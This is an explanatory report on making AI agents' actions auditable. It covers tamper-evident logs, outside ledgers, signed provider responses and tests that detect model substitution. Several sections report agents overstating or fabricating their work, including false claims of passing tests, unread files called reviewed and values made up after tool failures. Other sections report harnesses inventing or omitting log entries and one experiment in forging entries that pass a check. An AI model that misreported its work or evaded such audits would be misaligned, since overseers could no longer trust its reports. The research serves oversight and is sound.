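The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has generalised the idea under the name SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). It published the design, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, as a proposed standard in June 2026. An issuer signs a statement, for example that a piece of software passed a security test, and sends it to an outside transparency service. The service verifies the signature, checks the statement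 against its published registration rules and adds it to an append-only log. It then returns a receipt containing a signed proof that the statement is in the log. Anyone with the service's public key can check the receipt later without contacting the service.

The service could itself be dishonest or suffer a break-in, so the design requires it to let auditors replay the log and repeat the registration checks. An issuer can also register the same statement with several services. If a record has receipts from two services run by unrelated organisations, both services would have to cheat for a change to go unnoticed.

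SCITT has a weakness when applied to an agent's log. An issuer can decline to register a statement, so Birkholz and colleagues advise recipients to reject statements without a receipt. This works for software releases because customers can refuse to install them. But no customer receives the entries in an engineering firm's internal log, so nobody will notice a missing receipt until there is a dispute.

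Two individual proposals submitted to the IETF apply SCITT to agents, though neither is a standard. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman) specifies a signed record for every action, containing the agent's identifier, a hash of the action's parameters, the rule applied and the verdict. The records form a hash chain, but Toraman notes that the chain can't reveal equivocation without an outside witness such as a transparency service. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) keeps the record store separate from the agent, because an agent that records itself can't on its own provide non-repudiation to a third party.

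### Publishing a hash without revealing the prompt

Checkpoints and receipts let a firm publish evidence about a prompt while keeping the prompt private, but a plain hash hides a short text poorly. If the firm publishes a hash of the email recipient's address, a competitor who suspects that the address is one of 5,000 in an industry directory can hash all 5,000 in a fraction of a second and find the match. A field that contains only "approved" or "refused" takes at most two guesses.

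To stop the competitor from testing guesses, the firm can add a random value, called a salt or nonce. It picks a fresh 32-byte random number *r* for each message *m* and publishes *c* = H(*r* ‖ *m*), which cryptographers call a commitment. Each guess would then also need the right *r*, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. In a dispute the firm reveals *r* and *m*, and anyone can recalculate *c*. The firm can't substitute another message, because it can't feasibly find a different pair that gives the same hash.

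Guan (2026) warns about this kind of guessing in *AEX*, a proposal for signed responses from model providers, and recommends that customers supply a random value with each request. The provider returns the value in its response, so the value protects the prompt only from people who see the hash without it.

Toraman instead allows a hash made with a different secret key for each customer. This stops outsiders from guessing the input, but the same input always gives the same hash, so an observer could tell that two payments were for the same amount. An auditor who received the key to check one entry could also test guesses about all of that customer's other entries. A fresh random value for each entry avoids both problems and adds 32 bytes of storage per entry.

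None of this preserves the prompt itself. If the firm loses the text or refuses to produce it, the commitment shows that some text existed but not what it was.

### What the protection costs an agent

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built and tested a system that combines most of these methods. It records each agent action as an entry in a hash chain. After every 100 entries, it builds a Merkle tree and hashes the tree's root together with the result for the previous batch. It then writes this hash to a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly and that no single company can easily rewrite. The contents of the entries stay off the blockchain.

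The researchers generated an artificial log of 10,000 entries and tampered with it at ten positions, including the last two. They then ran the checks with different parts of the system switched on.

| Change to the log | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | Chain, trees and blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleted an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
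| Swapped the order | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Made a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed changes to the last entry, one position in ten, as explained above. The 90% figure implies that the simulated attacker didn't recompute the later hashes, because doing so would have avoided detection at every position. The fourth row is therefore the best guide to tampering by a dishonest firm. A second version of the log is internally consistent, and only the copy of the original hashes held outside the firm exposed it.

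Recording an entry with the full system took a median of 47.6 microseconds (millionths of a second), compared with 20.3 for a plain log, and each entry used 512 bytes of storage instead of 272. About one entry in a hundred took far longer, up to around 30 milliseconds, because the software had to prepare a blockchain transaction at the end of each batch. The software could do this in the background.

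The checks in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, which also cover identity and permissions, took about 174 microseconds for a request with one tool call. Aegis took much longer, with a median of 8.3 milliseconds, because it sends each tool call to a server and scans it for signs of an attack, as well as writing a signed, hash-chained record. In its test, 95% of calls took at most 14.7 milliseconds and 99% took at most 23.1. *Auditable Agents* doesn't time the signing separately, but the times for the other two systems suggest that the cryptography accounts for only a few percent of the total.

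All of these delays are small compared with a model call. Aegis adds about 0.8% to a one-second call and 0.03% to a 30-second one, and a run with 200 tool calls would take less than two seconds longer. False alarms probably cause more delay. Aegis wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), and holding one call for a person's approval could take more time than a month of signatures.

### Does a blockchain add anything?

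Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a blockchain is useful when two organisations are in dispute and did not agree beforehand on whom to trust. A timestamp is of little use to someone who distrusts the authority that issued it, but anyone can read a public blockchain, and a hash stored there survives if the firm goes bankrupt.

The estimated cost for 100,000 log entries in batches of 100 is $6,885 on Ethereum's main network and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. These estimates combine computing work measured on a test network with assumed prices. At one entry per second, batches of 100 leave the firm a window of 100 seconds in which it could rewrite the latest entries. Batches of ten would cut the window to ten seconds and raise the cost on the cheaper network to $22.95.

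The test results are weaker evidence for using a blockchain than they seem, because the researchers did not compare it with a timestamping authority or a transparency log. The last column of the table therefore shows only the value of having an outside checkpoint. The parties also still need some advance agreement, since a checker has to know which blockchain account belongs to the firm's recorder and has to get the entry and its Merkle proof from somebody, usually the firm. The paper acknowledges that a transparency log or timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have already chosen an auditor. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), which also proposes anchoring agents' records on a blockchain, acknowledges that these alternatives may offer similar properties under different trust assumptions.

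For the engineering firm, a clause in its client contract naming a timestamping service would serve the same purpose as a blockchain. A blockchain makes more sense for agents of two firms that have no contract with each other and no institution they both trust. Even then, submitting each checkpoint to two or three unrelated services would provide much of the same protection.

Whichever outside party holds the checkpoint, a match proves that an entry is the same today as when the firm lodged the checkpoint. It doesn't prove that the entry was true. If the harness sent the drawing to the outside address but wrote the client's address in the log, the hash chain, the Merkle proof and the receipt would all be valid. A match also doesn't prove that the firm recorded everything, and Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude completeness from their system's goals.

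## Can a log written by the agent's own software be believed?

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hash chain exposes a log that was false from the start. They made the harness aider, an open-source coding agent, omit and invent entries while it kept a hash chain over its own log. In 14 runs, aider left the model's reply out of the log. In another 14, it added a passage the model had never generated, reporting that the whole test suite had been run again and had passed. The hash chain verified on all 28 logs.

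The study's title refers to the courtroom idea, roughly as the researchers put it, that a party's account of its own conduct doesn't prove that conduct. They examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and found that none keeps a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Only three keep an append-only log written by the agent's own software, and one of those adds a checksum that the same software computes.

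A language model did this reading and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from a second company also found no framework that qualified. Human reviewers checked only other parts of the audit, so that finding depends on the two models. The audit covers the frameworks as released, and a firm that uses one may have added its own outside record.

### Can a careful reader spot a false log?

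To test whether a false log would look wrong to an auditor, Dai and colleagues ran five harnesses on fourteen programming tasks. Eight tasks recreated faults from real production systems, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software bugs. Each harness attempted each task twice using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, which gave 140 logs.

The researchers then copied 115 of the logs and made one change to each copy. They removed an entry, rewrote one (for instance, turning a failed test into a passed one) or added a made-up one. They refined these changes until a strong model shown the original and the copy side by side picked the altered one only 57.5% of the time, not significantly better than guessing. Three language models and a panel of volunteers then judged the logs one at a time.

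| Reader | Altered logs called altered | Untouched logs called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini's 85% detection rate is less impressive because it also flagged two in five untouched logs as altered. Claude was the most useful reader, but it missed half of the changes and was no better at detecting large changes than small ones.

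Missing entries were especially hard to spot. When asked directly whether each aider log was a faithful account, Claude flagged 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply as unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek flagged the faithful logs more often than the incomplete ones. The invented passage was easier to spot, and Claude flagged all 14 logs that contained it while DeepSeek flagged 11.

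The same readers were good at identifying the fault the agent had been working on. They named it in 74% to 91% of runs when they had the log, compared with 17% or less when they saw only the final code. A log can therefore be very useful for debugging but weak evidence in a dispute.

The models also overstated how much of their evidence came from outside the agent. Each had to quote the passages behind its answers, and a program worked out who had written each passage. Claude's own figure for the share of its quotations that rested on something other than the agent's words was 87%, but the program's count was 69%. The figures were 94% and 48% for DeepSeek, and 96% and 41% for Gemini. Even the lower figures are too high, because they include tool output that the harness itself had recorded. A firm that asks a language model whether its agent's log is well supported will probably get an overconfident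 answer.

### Gaps that nobody intended

Some logs in the study were incomplete even though nobody had tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model generates several, or a call with an argument the harness doesn't accept, the harness rejects the reply and asks for another. It saves neither the rejected reply nor the rejection.

In 28 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 generated 412 tool calls. The saved logs lacked 37 of them, about 9%, across 19 runs. The model had generated most of the missing calls together in a single reply. The logs also left out the refusals, which went into the model's next input and influenced the rest of the run. Yet no entry was false, and each log looked complete and orderly.

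Dai and colleagues found that 33 of 365 unaltered logs from all five harnesses would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. If the engineering firm's correspondence agent ran on a harness like SWE-agent, its log might omit a refused first attempt to send the drawing, and an investigator would have no reason to suspect it.

### Comparing the log with an outside ledger

The researchers found these gaps because they kept a second record, which they call a ledger, that the harness could not write to. The ledger relies on the fact that a harness has to call the model and act on its surroundings. A logging program between the harness and the model copied every request and reply. Another program recorded every process the harness started, each process's exit code, and every file that changed.

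A program then compares the two records. If a message appears only in the ledger, the harness left it out of the log, and if it appears only in the log, the harness invented or rewrote it. In the engineering firm's case, the ledger would contain the model's request to email the outside address, so the records would not match if the harness had logged the client's address instead.

The comparison needs exceptions, because a harness legitimately writes some text of its own, such as error notices. The table shows the method's results in four tests. The false-alarm column covers the check for invented or rewritten text.

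| Test | Alterations found | Untouched logs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Aider made to write false logs | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| New runs with DeepSeek as the model | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| New runs with GPT-5.5, all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more harnesses with GPT-5.5, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The result in the second row depends partly on hindsight. The researchers wrote some of the exceptions after reading those logs, and with only the exceptions they had named in advance, the program would have flagged 37 untouched logs instead of one. The third row is the best evidence because the researchers had committed every rule before the logs existed. To check that the rules weren't too loose to flag anything, they also compared untouched logs with the ledger from a different run, and the program flagged all 199.

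Dai and colleagues then gave a language model the rules, the exceptions and the ledger's contents, and asked it to add a false entry that would pass the check. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the log succeeded, because the program checked only whether the sentence had occurred at all. A one-line fix that allows each recorded sentence to support only one log entry caught all 50 attempts in a second round. The fix also flagged two of 21 untouched logs from one harness, which the original rules had passed.

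In a harder experiment, the harness reported failed tests as passed both to the model and in its own log, so the falsehood also entered the ledger's copy of the conversation. The record of processes still exposed it, because the test program had returned a failure code. This caught the harness in all 11 runs where it hid a failed test and raised no alarm on 14 honest runs.

The study covers only five harnesses, programming tasks of at most seven minutes and a single operator, so nobody knows how well the comparison would work on a week of office correspondence. The ledger doesn't include the content of the last tool result in a run, because the harness never sends that result back to the model. One of the two alterations missed in the third test was to such a result.

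The method also depends on the ledger's operator being honest. A firm that runs both the agent and the ledger could rewrite both. To check for this, the researchers asked the model's provider for its own stored copies of the conversations. In the third test, they retrieved all 708 calls, and every one matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls.

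The language models were no better at naming the fault when given both the ledger and the log than when given the log alone. The mechanical comparison of the two records made the ledger useful.

### What a claim has to name before anyone can check it

Even two good records won't settle a vague claim such as "our agent is safe". *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* uses the example of a firm that says "a person approves every external email". The paper argues that a claim about an agent can be checked only if it names four things before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the question and who writes each one, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

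The firm in the example has an agent that summarises documents in a folder and emails them. The paper rewrites the firm's claim to say that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. P-7 requires each such email to fall within a grant that a signed-in person approved before the email was sent. A grant is a permission from the firm's authorization server that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. The new claim is narrower than the original, since it leaves out emails without attachments and lets one approval cover a batch of documents.

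The agent, the authorization server and the mail gateway that every external email must pass through each write records. The claim is supported if the evidence shows that the records captured every email in scope and that each email complied. It is contradicted if the records show a single violation. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor must name the missing record. The paper works through the case in five states of the evidence, labelled A to E.

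In state A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which lets the agent email any address and includes an approval step. This shows what the agent could do, but not what it did in March, so the claim is undecidable.

In state B, three records agree about one email. The agent's log refers to a grant. The authorization server recorded at 10:02:11 that a user, Alvarez, had approved that grant for the same recipient and attachment. The mail gateway recorded the delivery at 10:02:15 and computed a matching hash. This email complied with P-7, but to support the claim, the auditor would have to match every other March delivery in the same way.

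State C concerns an email to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation that Alvarez apparently gave in the chat window, but no grant. The gateway recorded the delivery, and the authorization server's log, which is complete for the period, has no grant that covers it. This one email contradicts the claim about the whole month. The click on "yes" doesn't change the verdict, because the agent's own interface recorded it and P-7 requires approval through the server. The verdict doesn't settle what Alvarez understood or wanted.

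In state D, the agent's log again lacks a grant for an email, but the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. The grant may never have existed, or it may have been lost with the server's log. The email is undecidable, and according to the paper it would be a mistake to report a violation. The auditor should report the lost log as a separate failure.

In state E, the agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it passes every check. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway's log lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that isn't logged, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Another record is needed to establish who sent it.

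This case is a constructed teaching example, and the paper does not test the method on a real firm. The distinction between states C and D is still a useful correction to how people read logs, because a missing approval is evidence of a violation only if the log that should contain it is complete.

### Two histories, one log

State E shows the difference between integrity, which means that nobody has changed the log's entries, and completeness, which means that the log contains every relevant event. Financial auditors have long tested for both omitted and invented transactions. They look for omissions by tracing outside sources, such as confirmations from a company's customers, into its books.

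*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves that an agent's own log can't establish completeness. Suppose that in one history the agent sends emails *a* and *b*, each with a valid grant. In another, it also sends email *c* without a grant, and its software leaves *c* out of the log. Both histories produce the same log, so the log can't show whether every email had a grant.

An auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both histories. "Supported" would be wrong in the second and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable". Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints don't help, because the entries and hashes are the same in both histories. The auditor can tell the histories apart using the gateway's log, which contains *c* in only one of them. If a complete log of grants has none for *c*, the claim is contradicted.

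A claim is therefore much easier to contradict than to support, because one proven violation is enough to contradict it, while support requires evidence that no violation went unrecorded.

The proof assumes that independent parties record accurately and that the audited firm may omit actions but never invents them. Dai and colleagues' aider test shows that a harness can invent entries too. Allowing for invented entries doesn't make the log more trustworthy, since a firm that can invent them has more ways to produce the same log from different histories. It could, however, weaken a contradiction. In state C, the agent's own entry helps show that the agent sent the email. A firm has little reason to invent evidence against itself, but an employee might do so to frame a colleague.

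### The agent as a witness

An agent's closing report can be a poor substitute for missing log entries. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 such reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents with each session's record of commands and results. They found that 162 reports (37%) contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or didn't support.

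The researchers also analysed 339 false or unsupported claims that users had challenged and agents had then conceded. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. The agent had often done real work as well. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place. A reader who saw that the tests had passed would have had good reason to believe the report.

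Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured a simpler kind of false report. They asked agents built on twelve models to review every file in a collection, then checked which files the agents had read. They leniently counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the model. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent claimed that its review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap.

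The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%.

The problem was already known in 2025. Smyth and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that its o3 model made false claims about its own actions because training had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. In this test, 93.6% of incomplete reviews by the later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported 44 incidents in May 2026 in which agents acted against their users' intentions, and some involved fabricated results. METR wants outside investigators to have the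 complete transcripts of such incidents.

*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) found much lower rates. It tested fourteen combinations of model and harness on small programming jobs, each with a shortcut that made the job look finished. Over 12 runs each, most combinations never took the shortcut and then reported the job as done, and the two worst did so twice. The difference probably comes from the tasks. Smyth and colleagues designed theirs to be long and tedious, and say that simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. Their 67.9% therefore shouldn't be read as a rate for agents in general.

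The harness also causes some false accounts. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that when a tool failed, agents made up a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on their instructions. They reported the failure honestly when the tool's response stated plainly that it had failed. A harness that labels errors clearly will therefore get more accurate reports from its agents.

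An investigator can make the opposite mistake by reading the log without the report. In a small experiment in *Truthgate* (2026), a coding agent received tasks that it could not complete because two tests contradicted each other. In nine runs, the record of its actions alone would suggest a false claim of success, because the agent edited the contradictory test and then submitted the task as done. But in all nine, it disclosed the edit in its report. The report belongs in the evidence because it shows what the agent told the user, and the log is needed to check whether that was true.

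Yang and colleagues automated that comparison with a detector that identified 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and about 91% of its flags were correct. But it checks a report against the session's record, so it is only as reliable as that record.

A firm can also make some of its agent's false accounts easy to detect. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a design in which the harness signs a receipt for every tool call it runs, using a key the model can't access. If the agent cites a receipt that doesn't exist, the software can detect that the call never happened. This protects the firm from its agent's mistakes, but it doesn't protect the firm's client from the firm, because the firm runs the harness that holds the key.

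### What a second writer can miss

A second writer has to be independent of the party under suspicion. The team that runs the agent doesn't control the mail gateway in the March example, so the gateway's log can be evidence against that team. But the gateway and the agent may still be under the same management, and a client who distrusts the whole firm needs a record kept outside it, such as the model provider's copy or the log of the mail server that received the message.

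The kind of key matters too. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that checks agents' requests using a secret key it shares with each user. As with any shared key, the resulting record isn't proof to an outsider who distrusts the firm. Giving each user a separate private key would solve this, but checks would be slower and there would be more keys to manage.

Actions can also bypass the second writer. For example, a mail gateway has no record of a drawing that the agent put in a shared folder. Dai and colleagues closed this gap by confining each GPT-5.5 run so that the logging program was its only route to the outside, and no other connection succeeded. Such confinement is practical for a coding agent in a sandbox, but much harder for an office agent that needs email, calendars, file stores and the web. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which examines China's national identity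 system for agents, describes a similar limit. If an action doesn't pass through the system's signed channels, only ordinary evidence can tie it to the agent.

When the second writer does record an action, its entry may not identify who took the action. The gateway in state E recorded the account that sent the fourth email, but a person could have used the same account. The paper recommends that the gateway also record which program sent each message. A simpler precaution is to give the agent an account that no person uses, so that the entries at least distinguish the agent's actions from the staff's.

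The last problem is privacy. A ledger that copies every request and reply also copies every confidential document that the agent reads, so an intruder would have two places to find the drawing. In Dai and colleagues' tests on GPT-5.5, the ledger needed at least 1.08 times the storage of the original logs, and took 2.78 times in the format the researchers used. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* recommends that the second record keep only the fields that the verdict requires, with limits on access and retention. For P-7, those fields would be little more than the time, the sender, the recipient and the attachment's hash.

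A short record with fields chosen for one rule may not be enough to answer a later question. For example, a gateway log without the model's replies can't show whether the model asked for the email or somebody typed the request into the firm's log. A reasonable compromise is to keep the short record for every action and the full conversation only for actions that could do serious harm.

### A definition of agent nonrepudiation

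*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* formally defines its guarantee, agent nonrepudiation. For every executed action *xₖ* that the rule *D* covers (*D*(*xₖ*) = 1), the record must contain an entry that binds together the agent's identity *αₖ*, the observed inputs and outputs (*ιₖ*, *ωₖ*) and the action's position in the session, so that a verifier can detect any later change to any of them.

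In the engineering firm's case, binding identity prevents anyone from attributing the email to a different agent. Binding content prevents anyone from replacing the outside address with the client's, and binding order prevents anyone from moving an approval from after the email to before it. When several agents work at once, their actions may have no single sequence, so each entry also identifies the agent that acted and the agent that started it. From these entries, anyone checking the record can reconstruct who delegated to whom.

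The paper proposes to guarantee an entry for every action *D* covers by requiring the software to commit the entry before it lets the action take effect. An email, for example, couldn't be sent without one. Instructing the agent to log its actions isn't enough, because a bug or a dishonest operator could skip the step. But an entry written before the email is sent can't contain the mail server's response, so a working system would probably need a second entry for the result.

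The paper's own tool, K-Veritas, places a recording program at the point where the agent calls its tools. An outside service signs the start and end of the hash chain and receives only hashes, which largely avoids the privacy problem of a full ledger. But the recording program runs on the operator's computer, and the paper acknowledges that such software can't withstand someone who controls the operating system. An operator who altered the recorder could have it send hashes of false entries, and the service would sign them because it never receives the entries themselves.

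The definition leaves open whether anyone wanted the action done. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), proving that a person understood and intended a particular action is an open problem that more cryptography can't solve. The paper suggests either involving a person in consequential actions or formally proving that an action falls within the original instruction.

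## Can a provider deny which model answered, or what it said?

In the email case, the firm's log contains a model's request to send the drawing to an outside address, but the provider says its model never generated that request. A second log writer inside the firm won't persuade the provider, so the firm needs evidence that only the provider could have created.

The question involves three separate claims. Origin means that the text came from the provider's service. Identity means that the model named in the contract produced it. Computation means that the provider ran the model as promised, for example at the advertised numerical precision and without billing for tokens it never generated. Proving one claim doesn't prove the others. If a provider signs a reply from a cheaper model than the one the customer paid for, the signature proves the reply's origin but not the model's identity.

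A customer may accuse a provider of secretly serving something cheaper. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways to do this, including a smaller model at busy times, a compressed copy of the right model, a shortened context, less reasoning and a cached answer to a similar question. Each saves the provider money, and customers who see only the text can't detect it if it happens rarely. A provider may also accuse a customer of editing the transcript, as the provider does in the email case.

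### Edited transcripts

Xing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VCT*, point out that anyone can fake a screenshot or edit exported text, and that a shared link often shows whatever the platform's server currently holds. A recording of the encrypted connection doesn't prove what was said either, because both ends hold the same keys and either could have forged it.

Courts already receive records of chatbot conversations. In *United States v. Rinderknecht*, an affidavit cited the defendant's questions to ChatGPT as evidence of his intent. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI*, the plaintiffs submitted conversation records as evidence that a chatbot was defective. According to Xing and colleagues, the authenticity of such records depends on seized devices, later admissions, or the assumption that nobody has altered the platform's logs. That assumption is harder to accept in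 the two civil cases, because the company that keeps the logs is also the defendant.

### Signed responses

The most direct remedy is for the provider to sign what it sends. In Guan's AEX proposal, the customer asks for a signature when sending a request. The provider hashes the request and the complete response separately, signs the two hashes together and returns the signature with the text. The customer's software checks the signature, which would no longer match if the firm later changed the recipient's address in its copy.

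Most services send a reply in small pieces as the model generates it. AEX chains the hashes of these pieces, starting from the hash of the request, so the customer can detect a missing, altered or reordered piece. A reply that breaks off early lacks the final signature. Gateways between customer and provider often rewrite requests or filter replies, and each can sign a receipt for its change. If the customer marks the signature as required, a service that can't supply one should return an error instead of an unsigned reply.

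Checking is cheap. In Guan's tests, which ran on one computer with a simulated provider, it took a median of 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds.

AEX doesn't prove which weights the provider used or that the provider added no hidden prompt. Song objects that a signed receipt is only the suspect's own statement. This is a good objection to relying on receipts for the model's identity or computation, but the firm needs exactly that statement to prove that the response came from the provider. A signature also has some value for identity. If the response includes the model's name, the signature covers it, so the provider can't later deny having named that model. Independent evidence of a swap would then show that the provider signed a false statement.

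A consumer's chat history is harder to sign than a single response, because users regenerate answers, edit earlier prompts and delete conversations. The VCT design hashes each question and answer together, links them into chains with branches, and combines all the conversations in an account into one Merkle root. Both the user and the server sign the root, so neither can easily disown the history. Deleting a conversation leaves a marker that it existed. The user's devices also compare signed roots, which exposes a server that shows them different histories. The hashes and signatures added 0.9% to the storage needed for 21 KB of text. A user can share a signed excerpt, but it can still mislead by leaving out context.

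### Tests that a customer can run alone

Signing requires the provider's help, which a dishonest provider has little reason to give. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 120 studies of AI services and found only one defence against model substitution that a customer can use alone, model equality testing, which Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2024. The customer sends the same prompts to the service and to its own copy of the published weights, then uses a statistical test to estimate whether the two sets of replies could have come from the same model.

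With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical distortion about three times in four. In mid-2024, Gao and colleagues used it to check 31 endpoints (the addresses to which customers send requests) run by nine companies that served Meta's Llama models. The output of 11 endpoints differed from that of Meta's weights.

*API-TAIL* (2026) explains that honest providers also change a model's output, for instance through the temperature or a default system prompt, so a difference in output doesn't prove fraud. Its method looks at the pattern of the differences. Legitimate settings shift all the replies together, whereas a provider that sends some requests to a cheaper model produces individual replies that remain unusual for the advertised one. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) shows that a test can be cheap. When asked for a random number, models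 pick some numbers more often than others, and these preferences differ between models, so the distribution of one-token answers can identify a model.

Most of these tests need a reference copy of the model, which outsiders don't have if the weights are closed. A customer who buys a closed model through a reseller can use the official service as the reference instead. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) tested this on Anthropic's Sonnet and OpenAI's Sol, replacing them with cheaper or rival models partway through a conversation. After each turn, the tester requested four fresh replies from the official model and compared them with the suspect reply. One turn isn't enough, because even a genuine reply has a one-in-five chance of looking like the odd one out among the five. The test caught 86% of the substitutes after two turns and all of them after four, with false alarms in 5% of honest sessions.

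Such checks are worth running on resellers. An audit that Guan cites found 17 unofficial services that claimed to offer official models and appeared in 187 research papers. About 46% of the endpoints it tested failed an identity check. But the comparison can't catch an official provider that serves a cheaper model to everyone. Tests of this kind also need many replies, so they can't show which model wrote one short request to send an email.

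### Replaying a reply with the same random numbers

*DiFR*, Karvonen and colleagues' method for checking recorded outputs, gets much more evidence from each token. The serving software adds a random number to each possible token's score and picks the token with the highest total. A verifier with the weights and the seed can recompute these totals and measure how far each recorded token's total falls below the highest. Rounding differences cause a few small shortfalls, while substituting a cheaper model causes larger and more frequent ones.

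A common way to cut costs is to store each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. The method separated 4-bit copies from unaltered ones almost perfectly within 300 tokens, or roughly 200 words. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's cached intermediate results in 8 bits, took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The researchers also adjusted the compressed model's temperature to hide the difference. This defeated a simpler check that only measures how probable the recorded text is, but it didn't defeat the method that uses the shared seed.

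The check requires the provider only to accept a seed and disclose how its software picks tokens. The verifier reads the finished text in one parallel pass instead of generating it token by token. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which describes a design for networks of computers with many owners, estimates that such a check takes about 1% of the computation of the original inference. That looks optimistic, because Karvonen and colleagues cite a speed-up of three to five times, which implies 20% to 33%. Either amount is manageable if the verifier checks only a sample of replies.

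At temperature 0 no seed is needed, so a customer can already check companies that serve open models. A dishonest company could defeat the check by running the full model only for requests at temperature 0, so the check is better at finding honest mistakes. In an evaluation of companies serving the open model Kimi K2, some matched the reference version's tool-calling behaviour only 61% to 72% of the time. Anthropic disclosed a fault that had stopped its software from choosing the most likely tokens and had gone unnoticed for weeks, which shows that a provider can sincerely deny a problem its customers have.

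### Fingerprints of the model's internal state

A tool call may be only a few dozen tokens long, too short for a replay to detect compression reliably. Activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while producing each token, contain far more information. In a variant of Karvonen and colleagues' method, the provider reduces some of these numbers to a short fingerprint and sends it with the reply. The verifier runs the text through its own copy of the model and compares fingerprints. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit compression.

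The fingerprints are small. A similar method called TOPLOC uses 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. But they show only that the text matches the activations, not that the model generated the text. A provider could write a reply by hand, run it through the right model and obtain a valid fingerprint. This takes as much computation as generating a reply honestly, so fingerprints deter a provider that wants to save money much better than one that wants to fake its model's replies.

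A verifier normally needs a powerful GPU as well as the weights. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for the GPU by having the provider commit to its activations and prove selected values on request. On LLaMA2, this added 0.97% to the provider's computing time, and checking took 0.12% as long as an inference. According to the paper, the commitment checks don't establish where a reply came from, so a customer would still want a signature.

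### Committing to every reply and auditing a few

A customer can't rerun a model whose weights are closed, so the provider has to do the checking in a way the customer can trust. In *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026), the provider first publishes a hash of its full-precision model. For each reply, it records the scores behind every token choice and returns a commitment to them with the text. An auditor then sends requests that look like anyone else's. After receiving a reply, the auditor identifies itself and demands a proof.

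The proof recomputes the scores with the published model and gives their distance from the recorded scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. With Llama 3 70B, the distance exceeded 0.1 for 0.017% of tokens when the provider was honest, 1.7% when it used 8-bit numbers, and 11% when it substituted the much smaller 8B version.

A few thousand audits can expose cheating in a large service. Suppose a provider cheats on 10% of requests and an audit detects only 1% of dishonest replies. Each audit then has a one-in-a-thousand chance (0.1 × 0.01) of exposing the provider. After 3,000 audits, the chance that none has exposed it is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%.

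The scheme is weaker evidence about a single reply. In the tests, an audit detected 42% to 99% of replies from a substituted model, but only 1.3% to 10.3% of replies computed with 8-bit numbers. If the provider passed an audit of the disputed email request, a substituted model would be less likely, but 8-bit compression would remain quite possible.

Recording the scores reduced the number of requests a server could handle by at most 1%. The proofs took 400 to 900 times as long as ordinary inference, which is practical only because audits are rare. The prototype needs no special GPUs, but it produces its proofs inside a protected area of an Intel processor, so the auditor has to trust Intel.

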